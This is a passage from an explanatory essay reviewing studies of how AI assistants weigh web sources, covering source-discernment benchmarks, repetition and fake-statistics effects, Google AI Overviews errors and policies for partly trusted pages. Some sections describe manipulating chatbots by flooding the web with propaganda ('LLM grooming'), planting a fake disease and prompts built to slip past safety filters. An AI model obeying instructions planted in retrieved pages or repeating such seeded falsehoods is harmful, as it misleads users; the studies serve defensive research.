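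The 0.46 is harder to interpret than the 0.41. Ashkinaze and colleagues compare it with a ceiling of 1, but even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would fall well short of that, because the size of an update also depends on how far the claim is from the model's initial estimate. The 0.46 may also overstate how much the models act on their ratings. If those ratings were the only link between the expert scores and the updates, the expected correlation between scores and updates would be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice what the experiment found. One possible reason is that the model rates the site after seeing its claim and gives it a lower rating when the number looks absurd, in which case the 0.46 partly measures the model's reaction to that number.

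Asking for a rating did help. It raised source discernment to 0.089, from about 0.03 with the plain prompt, though this is still very low. Other prompts helped with other things:

- Asking the model whether its first answer had been correct made it better at keeping correct answers.
- Asking it to reason step by step improved its handling of true and false claims.
- Telling it to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but made it move too far in general and give up more correct answers.

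In the basic prompt, the model has only the user's word that the site published the number. If the model gives the user's word little weight, the named site may have little effect on its answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether this mattered with two small models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. One version of the prompt said that the model had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. Another presented the claim as a retrieved snippet. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, and neither version differed significantly from the original.

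That deals with the simplest form of the objection, but a real search would also give the model a whole page, with an author, a date and perhaps a reference. Learn2Discern gives it only a name and a number.

### When the track record is on the page

A model may ignore a site's reliability because it barely knows the site. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) avoid this problem by telling the model each source's track record. Their October 2026 benchmark has 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree about facts such as an item's location. They tested 13 models, including much more recent ones.

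In the main comparison, one source's earlier reports were right in seven cases out of eight and the other's in four out of eight. The model has to say which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which of the two conflicting answers it supports. The experiment then swaps the two records and leaves everything else alone. If the first source supports answer A and the second supports B, the effect of the swap is

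P(model chooses B, if B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B, if A's source has the better record)

This is 100 percentage points if the model always follows the source with the better record, and 0 if the records don't affect its choice. The table shows results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios for the eight models that could nearly always name the better source.

| Model | Names the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
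|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

The eight models have almost identical results in the first column, but their results in the second cover the whole possible range. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time the records changed places. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its answer, although it identified the better source in more than 99 per cent of cases. A developer who asks a model which source is better therefore learns almost nothing about whether it will believe that source.

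Zhang and colleagues don't treat any choice in this task as the right one, because nothing in the scenario settles which report is correct. Still, one source has a better record. When there are two possible answers, a report from a source that is right half the time gives no information, while a report from a source that is right seven times in eight makes its answer seven times as likely as the other. The real odds are less certain because eight reports are a short record. If nothing else separates the two reports, a model that must choose should choose the source with the better record every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

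A model with a low score in the last column may still respond to other kinds of evidence. In another comparison, two speakers either passed on the same original record or drew on two separate ones. This difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. GPT-5.4 was thus better than GPT-6 Sol at discounting a copied report, but far worse at using a track record. Some models also responded strongly to the order of the reports in the prompt, which was irrelevant. Order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one.

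When a trusted record in the prompt settled the question, all eight models in the table gave the correct answer at least 96 per cent of the time. They differed only when they had to weigh one uncertain report against another.

The comparison between models is somewhat uneven because the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off, while the commercial ones used their providers' settings. Reasoning models did much better with conflicting sources in the SMeL Test, so the Qwen models might have done better with reasoning on.

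Changing the prompt also made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tested several prompts on three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose, including each source's record, raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Putting the same facts in a structured list made no clear further difference, but when the list also included a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to about 65 points for both models. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point with every prompt.

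### What the newer results change

The two earlier benchmarks suggest that language models in general fail to act on what they know about sources. The cue study shows that by late 2026 this was no longer true of every model. GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 relied heavily on a record they could see, and a few added sentences made two much smaller models do the same most of the time.

Newer models may not be any better at acting on what they know about sources. Among the Qwen models of the same size, the one with the highest version number showed the smallest effect. GPT-5.4 could name the better source every time but hardly used that knowledge.

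However, the cue study tests a narrower skill than the earlier two studies. It supplies the track record, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol can tell a careful local newspaper from a careless one. Models in Learn2Discern misrated many sites, and a model that reliably follows its own ratings will do harm when they are wrong. The swap task also makes the model choose one of two answers, so it doesn't test whether the model declines to answer when its only source is a bad one. Nearly all the models of 2025 did worst on that task, the first in the SMeL Test.

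### Assistants that search for themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the sources. An assistant in everyday use gets pages from a search engine, which may filter out most bad pages or return many of them.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, studied the pages that four assistants cited in the second half of 2025. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to each assistant six times through its ordinary website, three times posing as someone checking the claim and three times as someone who believed it. They graded the cited sites mainly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

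| Assistant | Credible pages | Non-credible pages | Chats citing disinformation | Pages cited per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 20 |

The first two columns don't add up to 100 per cent because some sites counted as neither. Very few of the cited pages came from badly rated sites. But the ChatGPT models cited so many pages that about one chat in seven included at least one disinformation site, which matters if the user clicks on that link.

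GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6 per cent of its pages were non-credible. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sites on this subject, about three quarters of them to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. The problem seems to have continued. In September 2026 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

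GPT-5 sometimes switched into a slower "thinking" mode, and in those 58 chats 86 per cent of its pages were credible, compared with 70 per cent in the rest. Reasoning models also did better in the SMeL Test. But GPT-5 switched modes automatically, so the questions in the two groups may have differed, and the thinking mode may not have caused the improvement.

A list of links doesn't show which pages an answer relies on, so Vykopal and colleagues also split the answers into single factual statements and had a language model check each one against the cited pages. Credible pages supported between 72 per cent (Qwen Chat) and 81 per cent (Perplexity) of the statements, while non-credible pages supported less than 1.5 per cent of any assistant's statements. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible page, but it was the most fragile when it did, with such pages supporting about 60 per cent of the statements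 in the answer.

These results probably make the assistants look better than they are. Every claim already had a fact-checking article about it on the web, and 89 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. When no fact-checker has examined a question, there is less for an assistant's search to find. That may be one reason why more than a quarter of the citations in CiteTrace, which covers ordinary questions, came from unsuitable types of source. However, some citations of disinformation sites may have been harmless, since an assistant can cite a false story to debunk it.

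### The broadcasters' tests

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test of news answers with the BBC. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) adds that 31 per cent had sourcing problems.

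The 31 per cent covers sourcing errors in general, not just answers that trusted a bad source. The toolkit lists 14 kinds of sourcing error, and only three concern the kind of source the assistant used: the wrong category of source for the subject, a source with inadequate editorial control, and a partisan source used inappropriately. Most of the others are citation errors, such as giving no source for a key claim, citing a page that doesn't support the sentence, or linking to a page that doesn't exist. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since assistants compete with them for readers and use their work.

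Several of the toolkit's examples involve good sources. ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, even though the page it cited correctly stated that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one.

Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Sweden joined in 2024. Preferring a more reliable outlet wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the only problem with the story was that it was out of date.

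## What makes an assistant believe the wrong source?

Language models favour some kinds of source over others, but other features of the retrieved text can easily outweigh that preference. Researchers have identified several of these features by changing them one at a time. Others became known when assistants gave embarrassing answers in public.

### Repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received two small tables about the same invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. It had no prior information about the answer, and neither version was more plausible. The tables were attributed to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

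A model may lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its source, so the experiment measures how much naming the sources changes the model's choice. The preference for answer A's source is

P(model chooses A, with sources named) − P(model chooses A, with no sources named)

If a model chooses table A over table B 50 per cent of the time without sources, and 70 per cent of the time when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Each pair appears in both orders, so a habit of picking the first table cancels out.

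Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured popular sources, as those in Learn2Discern did.

Repetition could override the ranking. When the models saw the agency's table once and the social media user's table twice, under the same username, every model preferred the user's version, and the average preference shifted toward it by 30 points. The shift was 34 points when two different users posted the same table separately. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency's version.

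The models reacted about five times as strongly to a second copy of the text as to a second user's name. This is close to the reverse of what the evidence justifies, since a second copy adds no evidence, while a second user may add some. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore "simple repetition" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each pair of tables without repetition. The other, the student, learned to match the teacher's answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Training minimised

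0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With a prompt about credibility added, the effect of repetition on the choice between a government claim and an unattributed one fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2 per cent. The model's preference for the government claim also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The student had trained only on newspapers and individuals, so it had learned something more general than which of the tested sources to prefer.

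Deleting the duplicate table would have worked as well, according to the paper, but people on the web often reword what they copy. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paraphrased documents making one argument outweighed documents that offered distinct support. Its own solution is to group the records behind each claim before the model reads them, so that extra copies can't add weight. Someone still has to work out who copied whom to form the groups. Some newer models handle copying well when told about it, as GPT-5.4 did in Zhang and colleagues' test, but search results rarely show where a page's facts came from.

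### Impossible precision

A claim with a sample size and a confidence interval looks well researched. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check that such numbers make sense. Six models each read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, then gave their own estimates.

In one example, an analyst reports that a company keeps 75 per cent of its customers. The analyst's sample is 2,400, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range within which the true figure plausibly lies, runs from 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. For a share p and a sample of n, such an interval should extend on either side by about

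1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 0.017

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3 to 76.7 per cent. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow and would require a sample of about eight million. When the models were shown only the claim and told to review the statistics, all six identified this flaw at least 95 per cent of the time.

In the chat, Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on the model's estimate as

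(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Influence is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82 per cent, while the analyst said 49 per cent, with an interval from 48.97 to 49.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still settled on 52 to 55 per cent, an influence of between 0.82 and 0.91.

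Across all three of the study's subjects, the analyst had more influence when it described a sound method, and more still when it added valid statistics. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74 per cent of the increase that valid ones did. Jargon from the wrong kind of analysis had hardly more influence than a bare claim, so technical language alone wasn't enough.

The 74 per cent figure combines flaws that vary widely in how hard they are to spot. Another of these flaws is a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) of 0.00003, from an experiment that split 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 ways to make that split, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The models spotted this problem at most 23 per cent of the time even when they saw the claim alone, so a model that misses it may be unable to detect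 the flaw rather than failing to use an ability it has.

The stronger models did better on customer retention, where they could see the flaw. The analyst had 60 per cent of the total influence on Claude Opus 4.5 with no statistics, 60 per cent with the impossible interval and 72 per cent with a valid one, averaged over every arrangement of the other sources. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern. The impossible interval added almost nothing to the analyst's influence on these models, but it didn't reduce it either. It should have, since an analyst who reports such an interval has either made a bad mistake or invented it.

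Pradhan and Goley then tried warnings. Advice to think critically made almost no difference. A request to verify the statistics lowered trust in impossible figures, but also in valid ones. The strongest warning was a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence before and after the checklist for all three subjects.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
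|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

A likely reason the models lost trust in valid statistics is that they criticise everything when asked to look for faults. When they reviewed single claims, they criticised every valid one too. Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. The classifiers could usually tell valid numbers from impossible ones when the model read a claim alone, but did little better than guessing in the chat. If a model's internal activity doesn't distinguish sound numbers from unsound ones, a warning can only lower its trust in numbers in general.

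Pradhan and Goley conclude that no warning produced selective judgement. Their figures are slightly more encouraging, because the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, and GPT-5.4's trust in the valid ones barely fell. But such a checklist only helps someone who already knows which errors to expect.

A Swedish team tried something similar on the open web. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg made up "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. In 2024 they put two fake studies of it on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Chatbots began to describe the disease as real, although Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test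 Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls the information painfully obviously wrong. The studies also misled people. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited them in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper.

### Matching the question

Older models' answers seem to have depended less on a page's signs of rigour than on whether it matched the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A passage's win-rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

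They then edited the passages to see what changed the win-rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it slightly. But the win-rate rose substantially when they stated at the top that the text was about the question, although this added no evidence.

Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so the models had to judge each passage without information about its source. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also long out of date. Even then, GPT-4 was the only one that didn't strongly favor passages similar to the question.

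*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) later varied the credibility of the source. GPT-4o's accuracy changed with it, but the probabilities it assigned to its answers did not. By 2026, a description of a sound method was enough to sway every model in Pradhan and Goley's chats. Models may have gone from ignoring signs of rigour to relying on them too readily, though the experiments differ too much to be sure.

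Search engines have to select pages for relevance. This remains a problem for any assistant that searches, because the page that best matches a strange question may be a joke.

### Advice to eat rocks

In May 2024, for example, Google's AI Overviews advised eating rocks for their minerals, according to Fortune (2024). In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google says that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the answer became famous. Hardly anyone had written seriously about it either. Google calls a subject with so little good information a data void.

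The Onion had published an article about eating rocks, and a company that makes geological software had republished it on its own website. The overview linked to that copy. An assistant that classified pages by their web address would have attributed the article to the software company rather than to a satirical newspaper, so it could have followed Ahdritz and Kleiman's rule about fiction and still recommended eating rocks.

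Indicator lists more dangerous errors from the same week, including misidentified poisonous mushrooms. Google says it made more than a dozen changes, such as limiting satire and restricting users' posts where they could give misleading advice. It also says many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

Later audits don't show whether those changes solved the problem. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 by searching for trending queries. On Lin and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But about 40 per cent of the citations had no score, many of them to social media or company sites.

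Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked them against the cited pages. The pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1 per cent of the claims and didn't mention another 7.0 per cent. But the rock answer would have passed this test, because it summarised its source faithfully. The audit also left out Reddit and other social media pages when checking claims, and half of its queries were about sport, so it provides little evidence about odd questions whose only answers are jokes.

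Medical overviews did worse in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which estimates that the cited text supported only 57 per cent of the statements it could check, plus or minus about 12 points. Part of the difference may be due to method, because Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the medical study looked only at statements with their own citation.

### Copied propaganda

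Someone who wants an assistant to repeat a falsehood can fill a data void on purpose. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that support the Russian government. It copies all its material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This suggests that the articles are meant for software rather than people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for "large language model".

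Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited the network. Of the 34 answers that cited it, four used the link to support the falsehood, and only one clearly flagged the site as a source of disinformation.

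Some of this disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts and used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's regular audits come from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*. Writing propaganda on request is a safety failure, but it doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot believed a bad source.

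The same audits are an imperfect record of progress, because a chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that over that year they had gained web access and begun to answer questions they used to refuse. By January 2026 the rate had fallen to just over 28 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

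Other researchers counted all citations of state media, whether or not the answer was false. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots, and 18 per cent of the responses cited a source tied to the Russian state. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. But ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, so blocking RT's own address would not have caught it.

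The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, reported the highest figure, finding state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33 per cent, which counts repeated falsehoods.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids rather than grooming. Nearly all citations of the network appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched its stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. If grooming had worked, they argue, the network would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

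That argument seems too strong. A network trying to influence chatbots would have the most success on subjects nobody else covers, so both explanations predict citations in the same places. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void artificially. Their better evidence is the low overall rate, although 13 questions are a small sample even if each is asked many times.

More recent results suggest that chatbots resist most of this material. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also failed completely at a lower rate than ordinary search engines, whose results counted as a complete failure if every relevant one on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries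 above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Google replied that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

One of the stories exaggerated how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition against their president. ChatGPT told NPR that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in a separate test, Copilot repeated the false claim and cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites in a network that the French government had identified.

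Propaganda can also reach an assistant through a source with a much better reputation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited the Pravda network. An assistant that blocked all 150 of the network's sites could still pick up their claims from Wikipedia.

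## How should an assistant handle a source it only partly trusts?

Suppose a user's dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle and flashes a code that isn't in the manual. The assistant's search finds only one page that mentions the code, a forum post whose author says that tapping a stuck float switch free solved the problem. Ahdritz and Kleiman's rule doesn't settle how the assistant should treat this post.

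### Five policies for one forum post

| Policy | What the assistant does | If the post is right | If the post is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Answers from memory or with general advice | The user misses the fix and may get a worse guess | She avoids this mistake, though perhaps not another |
| Abstain | Says it found no reliable answer | She pays for a repair visit she didn't need | She loses nothing |
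| Attribute | Passes on the fix and says it comes from one forum user | She gets the fix | She wastes ten minutes, or more if she overlooks the caveat |
| Corroborate | Looks for a second source before answering | She waits longer, and may get no answer if nothing turns up | The search may expose the mistake, or find copies of it |
| Weight | Gives the fix with as much confidence as the forum's record justifies | She gets the fix, with some doubt | She knew it might fail |

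Say that a repair visit costs £90 and trying the switch costs the user £10 worth of her time. If the assistant abstains, she pays £90 whether or not the post is right. If it passes on the post and she tries the switch first, she pays £10 when the post is right and £100 when it is wrong. With a forum that is right 60 per cent of the time, her average cost is

0.60 × £10 + 0.40 × £100 = £46

so hearing about the post saves her £44. She would gain on average even if the post had only a one in eight chance of being right. But if the post told her to disconnect the leak sensor, a mistake could flood the kitchen, and with those stakes 60 per cent would be far too low.

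Ignoring the post is the worst of the five options here. The user loses as much as she would if the assistant abstained, and she doesn't learn that the assistant found nothing it trusted.

The value of looking for corroboration depends on how likely a second source is to exist. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that another page independently mentions the fix if it works, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Finding such a page raises the probability that the post is right from 0.60 to 0.90. Finding none lowers it only to about 0.53, because few people write about dishwasher codes. Suppose the post had instead reported that a bridge had collapsed in a large city. If that were true, there would be a 95 per cent chance of finding a second report, so finding none would cut the probability from 0.60 to 0.07. An assistant therefore shouldn't drop the dishwasher fix just because it couldn't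 confirm it.

To weight a forum post by its reliability, an assistant needs a figure for the forum's accuracy, which it rarely has. Inventing a percentage would be worse than saying "one person on a forum says". Attributing the claim this way doesn't require a figure, but it leaves the user to decide how much to trust a stranger, and she may assume that the assistant mentioned the post because it believed the claim.

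An assistant can use several of these policies at once. It can weigh the post to decide whether to mention it, look for a second source if a mistake would have serious consequences, and say where the answer came from. For the dishwasher, it might say that it found only one report of the code, from a forum user who freed the float switch, and that freeing the switch is quick to try with the power off.

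### Do assistants mention disagreement?

If a second page contradicts the post, an honest answer has to mention that too. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail to do this. It splits an answer into single claims and compares each with every retrieved document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A claim that mentions the disagreement usually isn't counted as conflicted, because a document counts as support even if it backs only part of the claim. For example, "Vaccination is recommended for everyone" conflicts with a page about severe allergies, but "recommended for most people, with some medical exceptions" doesn't.

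They tested three models on 100 questions with contradictory evidence from Wan and colleagues' collection. About half of the claims in the answers were conflicted. Asking for balance hardly helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of conflicted claims fell from 51.3 per cent to 50.4, and to 50.2 with a more insistent prompt. For Qwen3-32B, the insistent prompt raised it from 53.9 per cent to 55.8.

These scores count every document equally. On average, only about 15 per cent of the documents that took a side contradicted a claim in GPT-5.4 Mini's plain answers, and some of those may not have deserved a mention. An assistant that rightly left out a crank's website would score worse than one that mentioned it. The measure therefore suits questions where good sources disagree, but it can't show whether an assistant has given a doubtful source the right weight.

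### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document about the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, to help train them. The document asks Claude to use good judgement about search results, documents and the output of other software. Under it, Claude might reasonably trust an established programming tool while showing "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The document doesn't define an unreliable website or say how much scepticism is appropriate.

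Anthropic also publishes the core of its system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation in Anthropic's apps. The September version, in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has no advice on judging web pages, but it tells Claude to say so when it can't verify a figure, name or fact, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. That amounts to a rule for abstaining, though it appears in a passage about the limits of what Claude remembers from training.

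Anthropic publishes only part of Claude's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Claude's description of extra text, including guidelines on web search and citation, that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model's description of its own instructions isn't the best evidence, but if this one is right, Anthropic hasn't published its most specific advice on sources.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Under the revised Spec, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers conversations,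 memories and other evidence, but its purpose is to help the model understand what people want, and a model that knows the user wants her dishwasher fixed may still not know whether to believe the forum.

Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

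### Fixed rules or judgement?

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, because people who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation. For example, a rule against anonymous forums would have excluded the 4chan proof, and a rule that company websites are trustworthy would have let in The Onion's article about eating rocks.

But Askell and colleagues say rules make more sense when errors are so costly that people need to predict and check the model's behaviour, when its judgement may not be robust enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions often apply to web sources. A wrong dose can kill someone, several models have ignored a track record they were given, and the Pravda network seems to publish mainly for software to read. So by Anthropic's own criteria, there is a good case for at least a few fixed rules, such as never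 giving a drug dose based only on an unsigned page.

Anthropic has something close to a fixed rule for one part of the problem. Claude should treat instructions on a web page as information rather than as commands. Claude may conclude from a page that the dishwasher has a float switch, but an instruction on that page to recommend a brand of dishwasher has no authority over Claude. This rule is easier to state than a rule about truth because Claude can apply it without knowing how reliable the page is.

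### Vetted articles or the open web

The strictest rule is to let an assistant read only pages that somebody has approved. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared that approach with ordinary web search. They tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch ahead of a referendum on resuming Iceland's membership talks.

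The researchers used AI to write 287 questions based on the public debate. Google's Gemini answered each one twice, once using only the service's archive of about 670 expert-written, editor-approved articles, and once searching the web with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five reviewers then assessed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they thought unfit. The researchers call the reviewers domain experts, though they were social science students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with a background in European affairs.

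| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The archive's main weakness was coverage, since its articles dated from 2011 to 2013. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both versions, the web version answered 82 that the archive version didn't, while the archive version answered only eight that the web version didn't. When the archive lacked the material, Gemini usually said so instead of making something up, which is a fairly good way for a public service to handle a gap.

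The gain in trust is harder to measure. Reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date, because editors had already approved it, but they could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 6 and 35 per cent figures therefore aren't a fair comparison. The web figure is still informative on its own. Reviewers flagged about 10 per cent of the web citations, and with nearly six citations per answer, this affected more than a third of the answers. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness.

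Reviewers wrote comments on 77 of the flagged web pages, and some comments gave more than one reason. The most common complaints were that the source was partisan (17), that it was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer should have cited the original document instead of a report about it (15). Seven comments objected to a lack of references, seven to personal blogs and six to Wikipedia. Most of these complaints were about the kind of source rather than a particular mistake. One reviewer called odd formatting a sure sign of unreliability, but a well-designed fake would pass that test.

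Other comments show that a source's suitability depends heavily on the question. One reviewer flagged a source in an answer about facts but found it very appropriate in an answer about what people were saying in the debate. Similarly, reviewers flagged Vísir, a mainstream news site, as untrustworthy only for opinion pieces by members of the public, not for its own reporting.

Readers could not rely on the quality of the writing to spot a bad source. Answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying in scope or reading well in Icelandic. Reviewers did consider fewer of them publishable (47 per cent, against 81 per cent of the other answers), perhaps because the reviewers had just seen the sources.

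These flags are individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, so nobody knows how often they would agree. The researchers also acknowledge that reviewers who specialise in European affairs could seem pro-EU, which matters because many of the flagged outlets oppose membership.

### A list of trusted domains

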